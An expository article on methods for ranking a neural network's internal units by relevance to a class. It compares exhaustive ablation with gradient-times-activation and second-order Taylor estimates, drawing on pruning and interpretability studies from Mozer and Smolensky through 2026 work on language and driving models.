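# Ranking the internal features of neural networks by their relevance to a class

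## Internal features and two ways to rank them

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one number for each class it can recognise. To do this, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called internal features, some of which matter more to a given class than others. Some people rank these features to learn what a network relies on when it recognises, for example, a ski resort. Others want to delete the features it doesn't need so that it runs on cheaper hardware. There are two families of ranking methods. One removes a feature and measures how the output changes, while the other leaves the feature in place and differentiates the output with respect to it. Differentiation takes far less computation, and it sometimes gives the same ranking as removal.

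### From pixels to class scores

Much of the work on images concerns convolutional networks, which are stacks of layers that each process the previous layer's output. A convolutional layer contains filters, which are small grids of learned weights. Each filter slides across the layer's input. At each position, it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products and a constant. The result is a grid of numbers that are large where the filter's pattern is present and small elsewhere. A function called ReLU then usually replaces every negative number with zero, and occasional pooling layers shrink the grids. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) gives edges as an example of what early layers extract and car headlights as an example for later layers.

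VGG-16, a 2014 image network that several of these studies use, has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. Each neuron in a fully connected layer takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The last layer produces one raw number per class, called the logit, which is the class score. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the final numbers add up to one and can serve as probabilities.

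A feature's rank depends partly on whether the ranking uses the class's score or its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score because lowering the scores of other classes is enough to raise a class's probability. Likewise, removing a feature that supports only "wolf" raises the probability of "dog" without changing the score for "dog".

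A unit is one internal feature of the network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit broadly as any single number that the network computes from its input, including a weighted mixture of many neurons. Most rankings cover single neurons or, in convolutional layers, whole channels. A channel, also called a feature map, is the complete grid of values that one filter produces. A unit's activation is its output on a particular input. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) counts 4,224 channels in VGG-16.

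### Removing a unit and nudging it

Ablation means fixing a unit's output at a reference value, usually zero, and letting the rest of the network run as before. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, do exactly this: they force the unit to output zero, leave everything else intact and do no retraining. Write S for the score of class c and aₖ for the activation of unit k. The ablation effect is the score with the unit minus the score without it:

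Dₖ = S − S(aₖ set to 0)

A positive value means the unit raised the score on this input, and a negative value means it lowered the score.

The gradient, gₖ = ∂S/∂aₖ, is the rate at which the score S changes when the activation aₖ changes slightly. If a small amount is added to aₖ and the later layers are recomputed, the change in S divided by that amount approaches the gradient as the amount shrinks towards zero. Covert and Lee (2022) warn in *Propagation-based explanations*, a set of university lecture slides, that the gradient describes sensitivity, which need not have much to do with the effect of removing a unit. A unit whose output is close to zero may have a large gradient and still contribute almost nothing, because removing it hardly changes the activation.

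Multiplying the gradient by the activation brings the two ideas together. Suppose someone knows the score and its slope at the current activation and wants to guess the score at zero. The simplest guess follows the tangent line, which is what mathematicians call a first-order Taylor approximation. Going from aₖ to zero is a step of −aₖ, so the guess is

S(aₖ set to 0) ≈ S − gₖ × aₖ

and putting this into the definition of the ablation effect leaves

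Dₖ ≈ gₖ × aₖ

This product is gradient times activation. A channel has an activation at every position of its grid, so its estimate is the sum of the products over all positions. Molchanov and colleagues, who derive the same product for the training loss instead of the class score, take the mean over positions. Using the mean instead of the sum affects comparisons between layers but not the order within a layer, where all grids have the same size. They rescale each layer's scores before comparing channels from different layers.

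In a small example that shows all three quantities, the score depends on three units, S = 2a₁ + 0.5a₂ − a₃, and the activations are 0.5, 4 and 1. The score is then 1 + 2 − 1 = 2.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Score without the unit | Ablation effect | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Unit 1 ranks first by gradient and unit 2 by ablation, and both rankings are valid, because a small increase in unit 1 raises the score most while unit 2 contributes more to the current score. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with two investments, one returning 1.05 dollars per dollar invested and the other 10. The second is the better choice for new money. But if an investor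 has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 10,000.

The last two columns of the table agree exactly because the score is linear. Trained networks are not linear, and even one ReLU between the unit and the score can break the equality. For example, if S = max(0, a − 1) and the activation a is 3, the score is 2 and the gradient is 1. Gradient times activation predicts that removing the unit will lower the score by 3, but it lowers it by only 2, because the score stops falling once the activation drops below 1. Ancona and colleagues give the general relation for input features, and it also holds for units. The ablation effect equals the activation times the *average* gradient between zero and the current activation, whereas gradient times activation uses only the gradient at the current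 activation. If the score has flattened out there, which is called saturation, the product can be near zero even for a unit whose removal would lower the score a great deal.

How much this matters depends on the network and on the size of the step. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested this on a language model by scaling internal activations down by a growing fraction and comparing the drop in the answer's log-probability with the first-order prediction. The median drop stayed within about 10 percent of the prediction. That is encouraging, but the test used only eight chains of reasoning on maths problems and only the quarter of activations with the largest effects, and a median can hide some very inaccurate individual estimates.

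### Choices that change the order

Two people can both decide to use ablation and still end up with different rankings, because the definition leaves several things open.

One choice is which quantity to measure. The class score is the most direct. The loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce, depends on the scores of all the classes, and removing a helpful unit raises it. Accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) separates the drop in overall accuracy from the drop for each class. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, a unit whose removal lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points for one class and has no effect on the others lowers overall accuracy by only 0.02 points, so it would look useless from the total alone. Accuracy also changes in jumps, because a small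 change to an activation almost never changes a prediction. Its gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and gradient methods have to use the score or the loss instead.

The table above describes a single input, but ranking features for a class requires averaging over many inputs, and signed effects can cancel in that average. A unit that raises the score by 2 on half the images and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it changes the score on every image. Molchanov and colleagues found that this cancellation happens systematically. By the end of training, the average gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the signed product averages to almost nothing, while its typical size remains informative. They therefore take the absolute value for each image before averaging. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*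 (2026), which scores individual weights, squares the change in output before averaging over a task's inputs, for both the ablation score and the first-order score.

Whether to keep the sign depends partly on what the ranking is for. Unit 3 in the table comes last if the sign counts and ties for second place if it does not. The sign is needed to distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, but it can mislead someone who wants to shrink the network. When Molchanov and colleagues removed channels one after another, deleting those with the smallest absolute effect preserved more accuracy than going by the signed effect, which favours deleting units whose removal lowers the loss. They attribute this to large changes accumulating and destabilising the network, even when each looks beneficial alone. With either ranking, the effect of removing one unit is an unreliable guide to the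 effect of removing several, since redundancy between units can hide the importance of each.

The reference value for an "absent" unit can be zero, the unit's mean activation or its activation on some other input. The first-order estimate works with any of these. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, write it as the gradient times the difference between the activation and the reference, which is just gradient times activation when the reference is zero. Changing the reference can change the ranking, however. Suppose the three units above have mean activations of 0.1, 3.8 and 1. Resetting each to its mean changes the score by 0.8, 0.1 and 0. Unit 2, which ranked first with a reference of zero, now has little effect because its activation on this input, though strong, is close to its mean.

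*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that fixing units at their mean activation damaged performance more than fixing them at zero, though the mean might seem the less disruptive replacement. *AtP* (2024), a study of language models, rules out both and allows only values that the unit takes on another input. This rule is attractive because a network in a state it never normally reaches may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing unit.

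### Measuring agreement between rankings

Rank correlation expresses in one number how far two rankings agree: 1 for the same order, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and around 0 for unrelated ones. Spearman's version takes the difference d between each item's two ranks, squares the differences, adds them up and rescales the total for N items:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (N(N² − 1))

Suppose ablation ranks four channels A, B, C, D, and gradient times activation ranks them B, A, C, D. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 0 and 0, the squared differences sum to 2, and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If A and D had swapped places instead, the squares would sum to 18 and the correlation would be −0.8. Kendall's correlation is based on pairs of channels. In the first case, five of the six pairs have the same order in both rankings and one does not, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

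These coefficients treat every part of the list alike, so swapping C and D would also give 0.8. But a researcher looking for the single most important channel cares only about a swap at the top, and one looking for channels to delete cares about the bottom. Molchanov and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to recognise bird species, ablated every channel, and compared the resulting ranking with those from criteria that needed less computation. Within layers, the Spearman correlation with the ablation ranking was 0.73 for the absolute value of gradient times activation and 0.27 for the size of a channel's weights. Gradient times activation matched the ablation ranking much better than weight size did, but it still put many channels in the wrong place.

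### What each score costs

For each input, ablation needs one forward pass (a run of the network from input to output) per unit, plus one with nothing removed. The gradient needs one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output towards the input, giving the gradient for every unit along the way. According to Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, computing a full gradient often takes about 4 to 5 times as much computation as evaluating the function once, however many variables the function has. It also takes more memory, since the computer must store the intermediate values until the backward pass has used them.

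Ranking the channels of VGG-16 takes 4,225 forward passes per image by ablation and the equivalent of about five by gradient. For 100 images, the totals are 422,500 and about 500. If the reference value comes from a second input, recording it takes one more forward pass, so *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) gives the total as two forward passes and one backward pass. Faster computers have not solved the problem, because networks have grown too. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) face the same choice in language models, between measuring exact effects with one intervention per component and using a single backward pass that misses the curvature.

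The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of gradients over ablation. Removing a unit in a late layer does not require rerunning the earlier layers. More importantly, one forward pass with a unit removed gives the change in every class score, while one backward pass gives the gradient of only one score. The scene classifier that Bau and colleagues study has 365 classes, so ranking its units for all of them by gradient takes 365 backward passes per image, which eliminates most of the thousandfold reduction in computation.

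## Predicting the effect of removal from a derivative

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1988), proposed one of the earliest ways to rank units by a derivative. They wanted to delete the units that a trained network could do without, leaving a network simple enough to describe by a rule. The size of a unit's outgoing weights is a poor guide to whether it can be deleted, because large weights can cancel one another or lead to units that are saturated or have little influence themselves. And if a unit's output hardly varies, a constant in the next layer could replace it, whatever its weights.

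### A gate on every unit

Mozer and Smolensky instead define a unit's relevance by what happens without it:

ρ = E(without the unit) − E(with the unit)

Here E is the network's error on the training set. Measuring ρ directly takes a full pass through the training set for every unit. To avoid this, they imagine a gate α that multiplies the unit's output before the next layer receives it. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it is gone, so relevance is the change in E as α goes from 1 to 0. If E followed a straight line in between, the slope at α = 1 would be enough to predict that change:

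ρ ≈ −∂E/∂α, taken at α = 1

Backpropagation computes this derivative for every unit at once, without changing α. By the chain rule, ∂E/∂α is the unit's activation times the gradient of the error with respect to that activation. The estimate is therefore gradient times activation, with a minus sign because removing a useful unit raises an error but lowers a class score. The derivative fluctuated a lot during training, so Mozer and Smolensky kept a running average, with 80 percent weight on the old value and 20 percent on the new one.

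Their first test used a network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output. Input A alone was enough to determine the correct output, while B and C were only correlated with it. The values are averages over 100 training runs.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Relevance, measured by removal | 5.36 | negligible | 0.06 | 0.00 |
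| Relevance, estimated from the derivative | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations, so ranking inputs by weight would make B seem important. Removing B shows that it isn't, as does the derivative. But the derivative is useful only for picking out A. The estimates for the other three inputs differ by a few hundredths, too little to rank them meaningfully, and 0.46 is far below 5.36. When Mozer and Smolensky trim a network, they use only the order of the estimates, not their size.

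### Why the choice of error matters

In the second test, the output should be on when inputs A and B are both on (the rule) or when all four inputs are off (the exception). A network with two hidden units learns to use one unit for the rule and the other for the exception. The rule unit is more relevant, since by Mozer and Smolensky's count it accounts for fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs. The derivative gave it an average relevance of 1.49, compared with 0.17 for the exception unit.

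They got those numbers by differentiating the linear error, which is the absolute difference between the target t and the output o. With the usual squared error, the estimates were 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, which is the wrong order. The reason is in the derivative of the squared error for a single input:

∂(t − o)²/∂α = −2(t − o) × ∂o/∂α

The derivative of the squared error contains the factor t − o, which shrinks to zero as the network learns the input. The network always learned the exception last, so its remaining error was larger there than on the other fifteen inputs. If the network misses the target by 0.1 on the exception and by 0.01 elsewhere, the exception gets ten times the weight in the ranking. The derivative of the linear error has no such factor, so Mozer and Smolensky trained with the squared error and ran a separate backward pass with the linear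 error to measure relevance.

This problem also occurs with the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers now train on. Its derivative with respect to the correct class's score is that class's probability minus one. An image that the network classifies correctly with 99.9 percent confidence therefore has almost no influence on a ranking by loss gradient, even if removing a unit would ruin the classification. Differentiating the class score instead of the loss avoids the problem.

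### Trimming one unit at a time

To shrink a network, Mozer and Smolensky train it until its outputs are close enough to the targets, estimate each unit's relevance, delete the lowest-ranked unit, and repeat. They tested this on the task of telling eastbound toy trains from westbound ones. Each train has seven features, six of which are partly correlated with its direction, but the right two are enough to determine it. A trained network used nearly all seven. Trimming the inputs to two left a sufficient pair in all 100 runs. Only two of the 21 possible pairs are sufficient, so deleting inputs at random would succeed 9.5 percent of the time. Other trimming procedures they tried succeeded in 50 to 90 percent of runs.

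Trimming hidden units also helped learning. On a task where two inputs select which of four others to copy to the output, networks with four hidden units failed to learn in 17 percent of runs. Networks that started with eight and were trimmed to four never failed, and they needed slightly less training in total, with a median of 45 passes through the data compared with 52.

These results are evidence for the whole procedure more than for the derivative alone, because the network retrains after every deletion. Retraining can repair the damage from a poor choice and provides a new ranking for the next one. However, Mozer and Smolensky noticed that removing a hidden unit often left performance acceptable even without retraining. This surprised them because they had expected a network with spare units to use all of them.

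### Which term of the series to keep

A year later, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), also estimated the effect of deletion from derivatives, but they threw away the term that Mozer and Smolensky had kept. They ranked individual weights. Write u for a weight, g for the first derivative of the error with respect to it and h for the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope itself changes. Deleting the weight is a step of −u, and the Taylor series for the resulting change in error begins

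change in E ≈ −g × u + ½ × h × u²

A network that has finished training is at a minimum of the error, where the slope is zero, so the first term vanishes. Le Cun and colleagues rank weights by the second term, ½hu², which they call saliency. For example, suppose the error is (u − 3)² and training has reached the minimum at u = 3, where the slope is 0 and the second derivative is 2. Deleting the weight sets u to 0 and raises the error by 9. The second-order term gives the same value, ½ × 2 × 3² = 9, while the first-order estimate is 0.

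Saliency relies on three assumptions. One is that the network is at a minimum of the error. Another is that the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate effects, so that second derivatives involving pairs of weights can be ignored. Le Cun and colleagues had a practical reason to assume this, since even their network of about 2,600 free parameters has 6.5 million second derivatives. The third is that terms beyond the second order are small. On a network for reading handwritten digits, the predicted rise in error matched the actual rise until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30 percent. Beyond that the prediction diverged from the actual error, which they attribute to both the pairwise terms and the higher-order ones.

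Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, restored the pairwise terms and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, make the more basic objection that a Taylor series is reliable for small changes, and deleting a weight isn't necessarily a small change. This objection also applies to the first-order estimate. In a small network they tested, low saliencies predicted the effect of deletion fairly well at first but less well after some pruning, even with retraining and new saliencies. They also point out that people often stop training before the slope reaches zero, but they consider this a minor problem because the first-order term is easy to put back.

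In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues returned to the first-order term and applied it to whole channels, which gives the gradient of the training loss times the activation. This estimate omits a remainder equal to half the second derivative, taken at some point between zero and the channel's output, times the output squared. They drop it mainly because it takes a lot of computation and partly because ReLU tends to keep it small.

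Le Cun and colleagues' argument that the slope is zero after training doesn't rule this out. The slope is zero only on average, and Molchanov and colleagues take the absolute value for each image before averaging. If y, the gradient times the activation on one image, is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, then y averages 0 but |y| averages σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The score therefore measures how much y varies from image to image.

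Averaging the absolute values of the first-order estimates for each image is not quite the same as approximating the effect of removal better. Suppose two images have errors (u − 2)² and (u − 4)². The average error is lowest at u = 3, where the slopes are 2 and −2. The first-order estimates for deleting the weight, which sets u to 0, are −6 and 6. Their average absolute value is 6, which is usable although the true average rise is 9. But if both images had the error (u − 3)², both slopes would be 0 and so would the score, although deletion would still raise the error by 9. The absolute value works only to the extent that the slopes for different images have opposite signs at the units that matter. Whether they do in real networks has to be measured.

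### Checking the estimate against exhaustive ablation

Molchanov and colleagues checked the estimate against the exhaustive ablation of VGG-16 described earlier, whose ranking they call the oracle. The bird photographs came from Birds-200, which covers 200 species and has nearly 6,000 training images. The network reached 72.2 percent test accuracy on this dataset.

The oracle shows that importance generally declines with depth, and that layers followed by pooling are more important than others. But every layer has some channels near the top of the overall ranking and some near the bottom. Many channels have almost no effect on the loss when removed alone.

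Within layers, the average correlation was 0.73 for gradient times activation, compared with 0.59 for the second-derivative score of Optimal Brain Damage and 0.56 for a channel's mean activation. The correlation for gradient times activation varied widely by layer. It was 0.95 in the first layer and 0.90 in the second, fell to 0.54 in the eighth, and was back up to 0.77 in the thirteenth and last convolutional layer. The estimate is therefore least reliable in the middle of the network. *FAIR-Pruner* (2025) cites a warning from earlier research that in some layers, especially deep ones, removing a unit with a small first-order score can still raise the loss noticeably.

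The same comparison on AlexNet, an older and smaller image network, and on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs, gave these correlations with the oracle:

| Network and images | Within layers | Across layers, raw scores | Across layers, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Birds-200 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, Flowers-102 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| AlexNet, Birds-200 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
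| AlexNet, Flowers-102 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The last row is the only one without transfer to a new task, because AlexNet was originally trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It is also the row where gradient times activation compares least well with the other criteria. The size of a channel's weights did about as well within layers, at 0.57, and better across layers, at 0.67 without any normalisation. The second-derivative score reached 0.72. Among the criteria that need little compute, gradient times activation was therefore clearly the best only on networks adapted to small datasets.

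### Putting layers on one scale

The third column of the table is much worse than the second because raw scores depend on the layer. In VGG-16 they are generally larger in the first layers, so a ranking of all channels together mostly reflects which layer each channel is in. Molchanov and colleagues correct this by dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. If one layer has two channels scoring 30 and 40 and another has two scoring 0.3 and 0.4, the divisors are 50 and 0.5, and the scores in both layers become 0.6 and 0.8.

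That makes the scores comparable, but it assumes that every layer matters equally as a whole, because the squared scores in each layer now add up to one. Channels in larger layers therefore tend to score lower. In VGG-16 the first layer has 64 channels and the last has 512, so if all the channels within each layer were equally important, each would score 0.125 in the first layer and about 0.044 in the last. This happens to fit the decline in importance with depth that the oracle showed, but it might not in a network with a different shape.

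### Why the signed ranking did worse

Molchanov and colleagues found that the absolute ranking preserves more accuracy than the signed one. They used the oracle's exact values, so errors in the gradient estimate can't explain the result. They fixed both rankings at the start and did no retraining.

Following the sign could gain little, because the full network's training loss was only 0.00461 and the loss can't go below zero. It could do more harm, because a channel whose removal lowers the loss still affects the output, and the effects of removing several such channels don't simply add up. Suppose a network's output is 5, the target is 4, and the loss is the squared difference, which is 1. Three channels each add 1 to the output. Removing any one of them lowers the loss to 0, so each looks harmful, but removing all three brings the output to 2 and raises the loss to 4. Removing several channels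 that contribute nothing to the output, by contrast, would do no harm.

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, found the same problem with Optimal Brain Damage. Its squared scores correlated well with the effect of ablation, but pruning by the original signed scores worked poorly. In deep networks some of the second derivatives are negative, contrary to what Le Cun and colleagues assumed, and pruning by signed score removes the units with negative derivatives first.

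### Gates in newer networks

The 2019 paper revised the 2016 method, which worked poorly on networks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. On ResNet-101, a network of this kind with about a hundred layers, the correlation between the old score and ablation across all layers was only 0.29 on ImageNet. The new method returns to Mozer and Smolensky's gates. It defines importance as the squared change in loss on removal and estimates it by the squared derivative of the loss with respect to the gate. Squaring removes the sign, as the absolute value does, and the new scores need no rescaling between layers. Their correlation with ablation across all layers of ResNet-101 was 0.97.

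The position of the gate made a large difference. ResNets contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract each channel's mean over the current batch of images, divide by its standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. The 2019 experiments on ResNet-18, a smaller relative trained on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, compare gates before and after batch normalisation with a greedy oracle, which uses exact ablation to find the best unit to remove at each step. For the first convolution in each block, the correlation with the oracle was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalisation and 0.275 with the gate before it. Across all layers, the figures were 0.924 and 0.295.

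Molchanov and colleagues attribute the drop to batch normalisation, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. If a gate halves a channel just before normalisation, the standard deviation also halves, so dividing by it restores the channel's original scale. Changing the gate slightly therefore has almost no effect on the batch's loss, and the derivative is close to zero, even though setting the gate to zero removes the channel's pattern. The cancellation holds for the batch as a whole but not for each image separately, which would explain why taking the gradient image by image raised the correlation for the first convolutions from 0.275 to 0.642.

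Adding the second-order term to the gates after normalisation improved the correlation across layers from 0.924 to 0.957. But second derivatives took too much memory on ImageNet, so all the larger experiments use the first-order score.

The greedy oracle is an approximation, since the best pair to remove may not include the best single unit. To see how much this matters, the 2019 study tested every combination of filters in the 16-filter first layer of a small network. When only a few filters were removed, the best combination was not significantly better than the greedy choice.

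### Rankings go out of date

Every deletion changes the network, so a ranking made beforehand gradually becomes inaccurate. Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017), in *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, showed how quickly this can happen in small networks of 100 hidden units trained on handwritten digits. When they ranked the units once and deleted them in that order, the error rose immediately, even though one of the rankings came from exact ablation. When they repeated the ablation after each deletion, they could remove almost 60 percent of the units in a one-layer network and up to 40 percent in a two-layer network without retraining or a major loss of performance.

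One possible reason comes from a network they trained to compute the cosine function, in which some units had learned to cancel one another. Deleting the first unit in such a group sharply increased the error, and deleting the rest brought it back down. If one unit adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, each looks essential while both are present, but once one is gone, the other only adds error.

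The derivative estimates did worse than exact ablation in these experiments, and the first-order estimate was usually the worst. Sharma and colleagues plotted the error as they varied individual gates and found curves too irregular for a straight line or a parabola to fit. This is a fair criticism of the method, but they differentiated the squared error in networks with close to 100 percent accuracy, the same situation where Mozer and Smolensky had found the first derivative misleading. Their results may therefore understate how accurate the first-order estimate can be.

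Re-ranking also helps the derivative estimates in larger networks. In the 2019 study, fixed rankings did clearly worse on ResNet-18 without retraining than rankings recomputed during removal. Removing about half of ResNet-101's roughly 20,000 channels gave an ImageNet error rate of 24.6 percent when they were removed 100 at a time with retraining in between, and 25.3 percent when they were removed all at once before retraining. Retraining evidently makes up for much, but not all, of a bad ranking.

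Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, separated the two effects by pruning individual weights in up to 140 steps, recomputing the scores at each step without retraining. More steps greatly reduced the damage to the training loss. After 95.6 percent of a ResNet's weights were removed, the loss had risen by 1.36 with the first-order score and 1.22 with both terms, which differ by much less than the variation between runs. With Optimal Brain Damage it rose by 1.95. This makes sense because the network is at a minimum only before the first pruning step. After that, the slope that Optimal Brain Damage ignores is no longer zero. However, a smaller rise in loss was only weakly related to better accuracy after retraining.

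The same drift occurs in language models. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and compared the ranks of the surviving parts before and after. The rank correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 with 10 percent removed and 0.69 to 0.77 with 50 percent removed. The most and least important parts mostly kept their places, while those in the middle moved around. A single ranking is therefore fairly safe for light pruning, which removes only the bottom of the list, but less reliable when the cutoff falls in the middle, where ranks change most.

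### Derivative scores in 2025 and 2026

Absolute first-order scores remain a standard way to prune large models. In language models, the usual version multiplies each weight by its gradient and sums the absolute values over each group of weights that must be removed together, such as an attention head (a component that moves information between words) or a channel in a layer between attention steps. Salim and colleagues computed their scores from as few as 32 examples per dataset. *Before Parc Fermé* (2026) uses this kind of score to shrink a language model for driving during reinforcement learning, deleting the lowest-scoring groups at several points.

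Memory use is now the main drawback, since the gradients of all the weights need about as much space as the weights themselves. According to *TriSP* (2026), some methods avoid this by computing gradients only for LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a model for retraining. One of them, LoRAPrune, could prune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a method that deletes weights to suppress a particular behaviour of a language model. The method computes one score from examples of the behaviour and keeps its sign, because the aim is to make those responses less likely. It computes a second score from examples of what the model should still be able to do, and takes the absolute value because any large change there is unwelcome. The scale of the signed scores varies between weight matrices, much as Molchanov and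 colleagues found between layers, so the method converts them to percentile ranks within each matrix.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, show how much a ranking depends on the loss used to compute it. They pruned Alpamayo-1.5-10B, a driving model with two parts. A vision-language model looks at camera images and writes out its reasoning, and a second network, the action expert, turns this into a path for the car over ten steps. They put a gate on each attention head and channel and take the absolute derivative of a loss with respect to each gate, averaged over 100 driving clips. The vision-language model can be ranked using either of two losses, one for the written reasoning and one for the path. The two rankings largely agree up to layer 21 of 36 but diverge in the later layers.

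They then removed 24 percent of the model's parameters, all from the vision-language part, and did not retrain it. The first column below is the average distance between the true path and the best of six predicted ones. The second is the score on a set of questions about driving scenes, where a model that always answers "yes" gets 37.6.

| Ranking used for pruning | Path error, metres | Question score |
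|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 0.84 | 73.2 |
| Reasoning loss only | 1.58 | 30.2 |
| Path loss only | 1.01 | 37.0 |
| The higher of a unit's two ranks | 0.95 | 68.8 |

Neither ranking on its own preserved the model's ability to answer questions. Kim and colleagues think the ranking from the reasoning loss failed because that loss covers only the written reasoning, so it protects the ability to produce such text more than a general understanding of the scene.

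Using the derivative, Kim and colleagues could remove far more from the action expert. The lowest-ranked 90 percent of channels in the layers between attention steps accounted for only 1.8 percent of the total score. After the cut to the vision-language part, they deleted 93.75 percent of these channels, leaving 516 of 8,256 in each layer, and the path error went from 0.950 to 0.951 metres. Keeping the same number of channels at random gave an error of 3.466 metres, so it matters which ones stay. But ranking channels by the size of their weights worked about as well as using the derivative on ordinary test scenes, and was significantly worse only on unusual scenes at the two highest levels of pruning.

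## Removing single units and measuring each class

Most pruning methods score a unit by its effect on the whole task, because that matters most for making a network smaller. People who want to understand a network usually start from what makes a unit respond. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Ari Morcos and three colleagues at DeepMind tested the natural assumption that if a unit is strongly active on waterfalls and quiet on everything else, the network needs it to recognise waterfalls. They found no support for it. The dispute that followed was largely about whether to measure the damage from removing a unit over all classes together or one class at a time.

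### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues measure how strongly a unit favours one class with a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its mean activation on all the other classes. A channel's activation on an input is its average over the grid. The index is 0 for a unit with the same mean on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one class. A unit that averages 6 on ski resorts and 2 on everything else gets (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5.

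They computed the index for the units of three networks: a small fully connected one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. Then they set each unit to zero and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. In the digit network, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels also raised the loss no more than removing unselective ones.

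Depth alone can produce some of a negative correlation like this. In all three networks, removing early units did more damage than removing late ones, and in the two convolutional networks selectivity rose with depth. Pooling the layers therefore pairs low selectivity with large damage even if selectivity makes no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation layer by layer, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. This result is less striking than −0.428 suggests, but it still counts against ranking units by selectivity, because the selective units are mostly in the later layers.

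Other results in the same study also suggested that good networks don't depend much on any single unit. Networks trained with batch normalisation had less selective channels than those trained without it, and they lost less accuracy when Morcos and colleagues removed channels in random order. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct ones. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained with various settings, robustness to removal had a Spearman correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying a network through such units could be misleading.

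The index has some odd properties. With ten classes, a unit that is equally active on two of them and silent on the rest scores 0.8. A unit that is equally active on nine and silent on the tenth scores 0.06, although its silence identifies the tenth class perfectly. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class would score low, so they repeated the experiments with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation carries about an input's class, across all classes. The results were similar, so the choice of index doesn't explain them.

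### One class at a time

Overall accuracy can change little even when accuracy on one class falls sharply, so Bolei Zhou and colleagues repeated the removals in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and recorded the change in accuracy for each class. Their main example is an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. The validation set has 200 images of each kind.

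One channel in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Setting it to zero lowers overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowers accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Averaged over 365 equally common classes, these two losses come to 38/365, or about 0.1 points, half of the total drop. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowers accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

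In the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plot, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. For more than half of the units in the last of those layers, however, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a unit also slightly raised accuracy on some classes, but those classes had no obvious connection to what the unit responded to.

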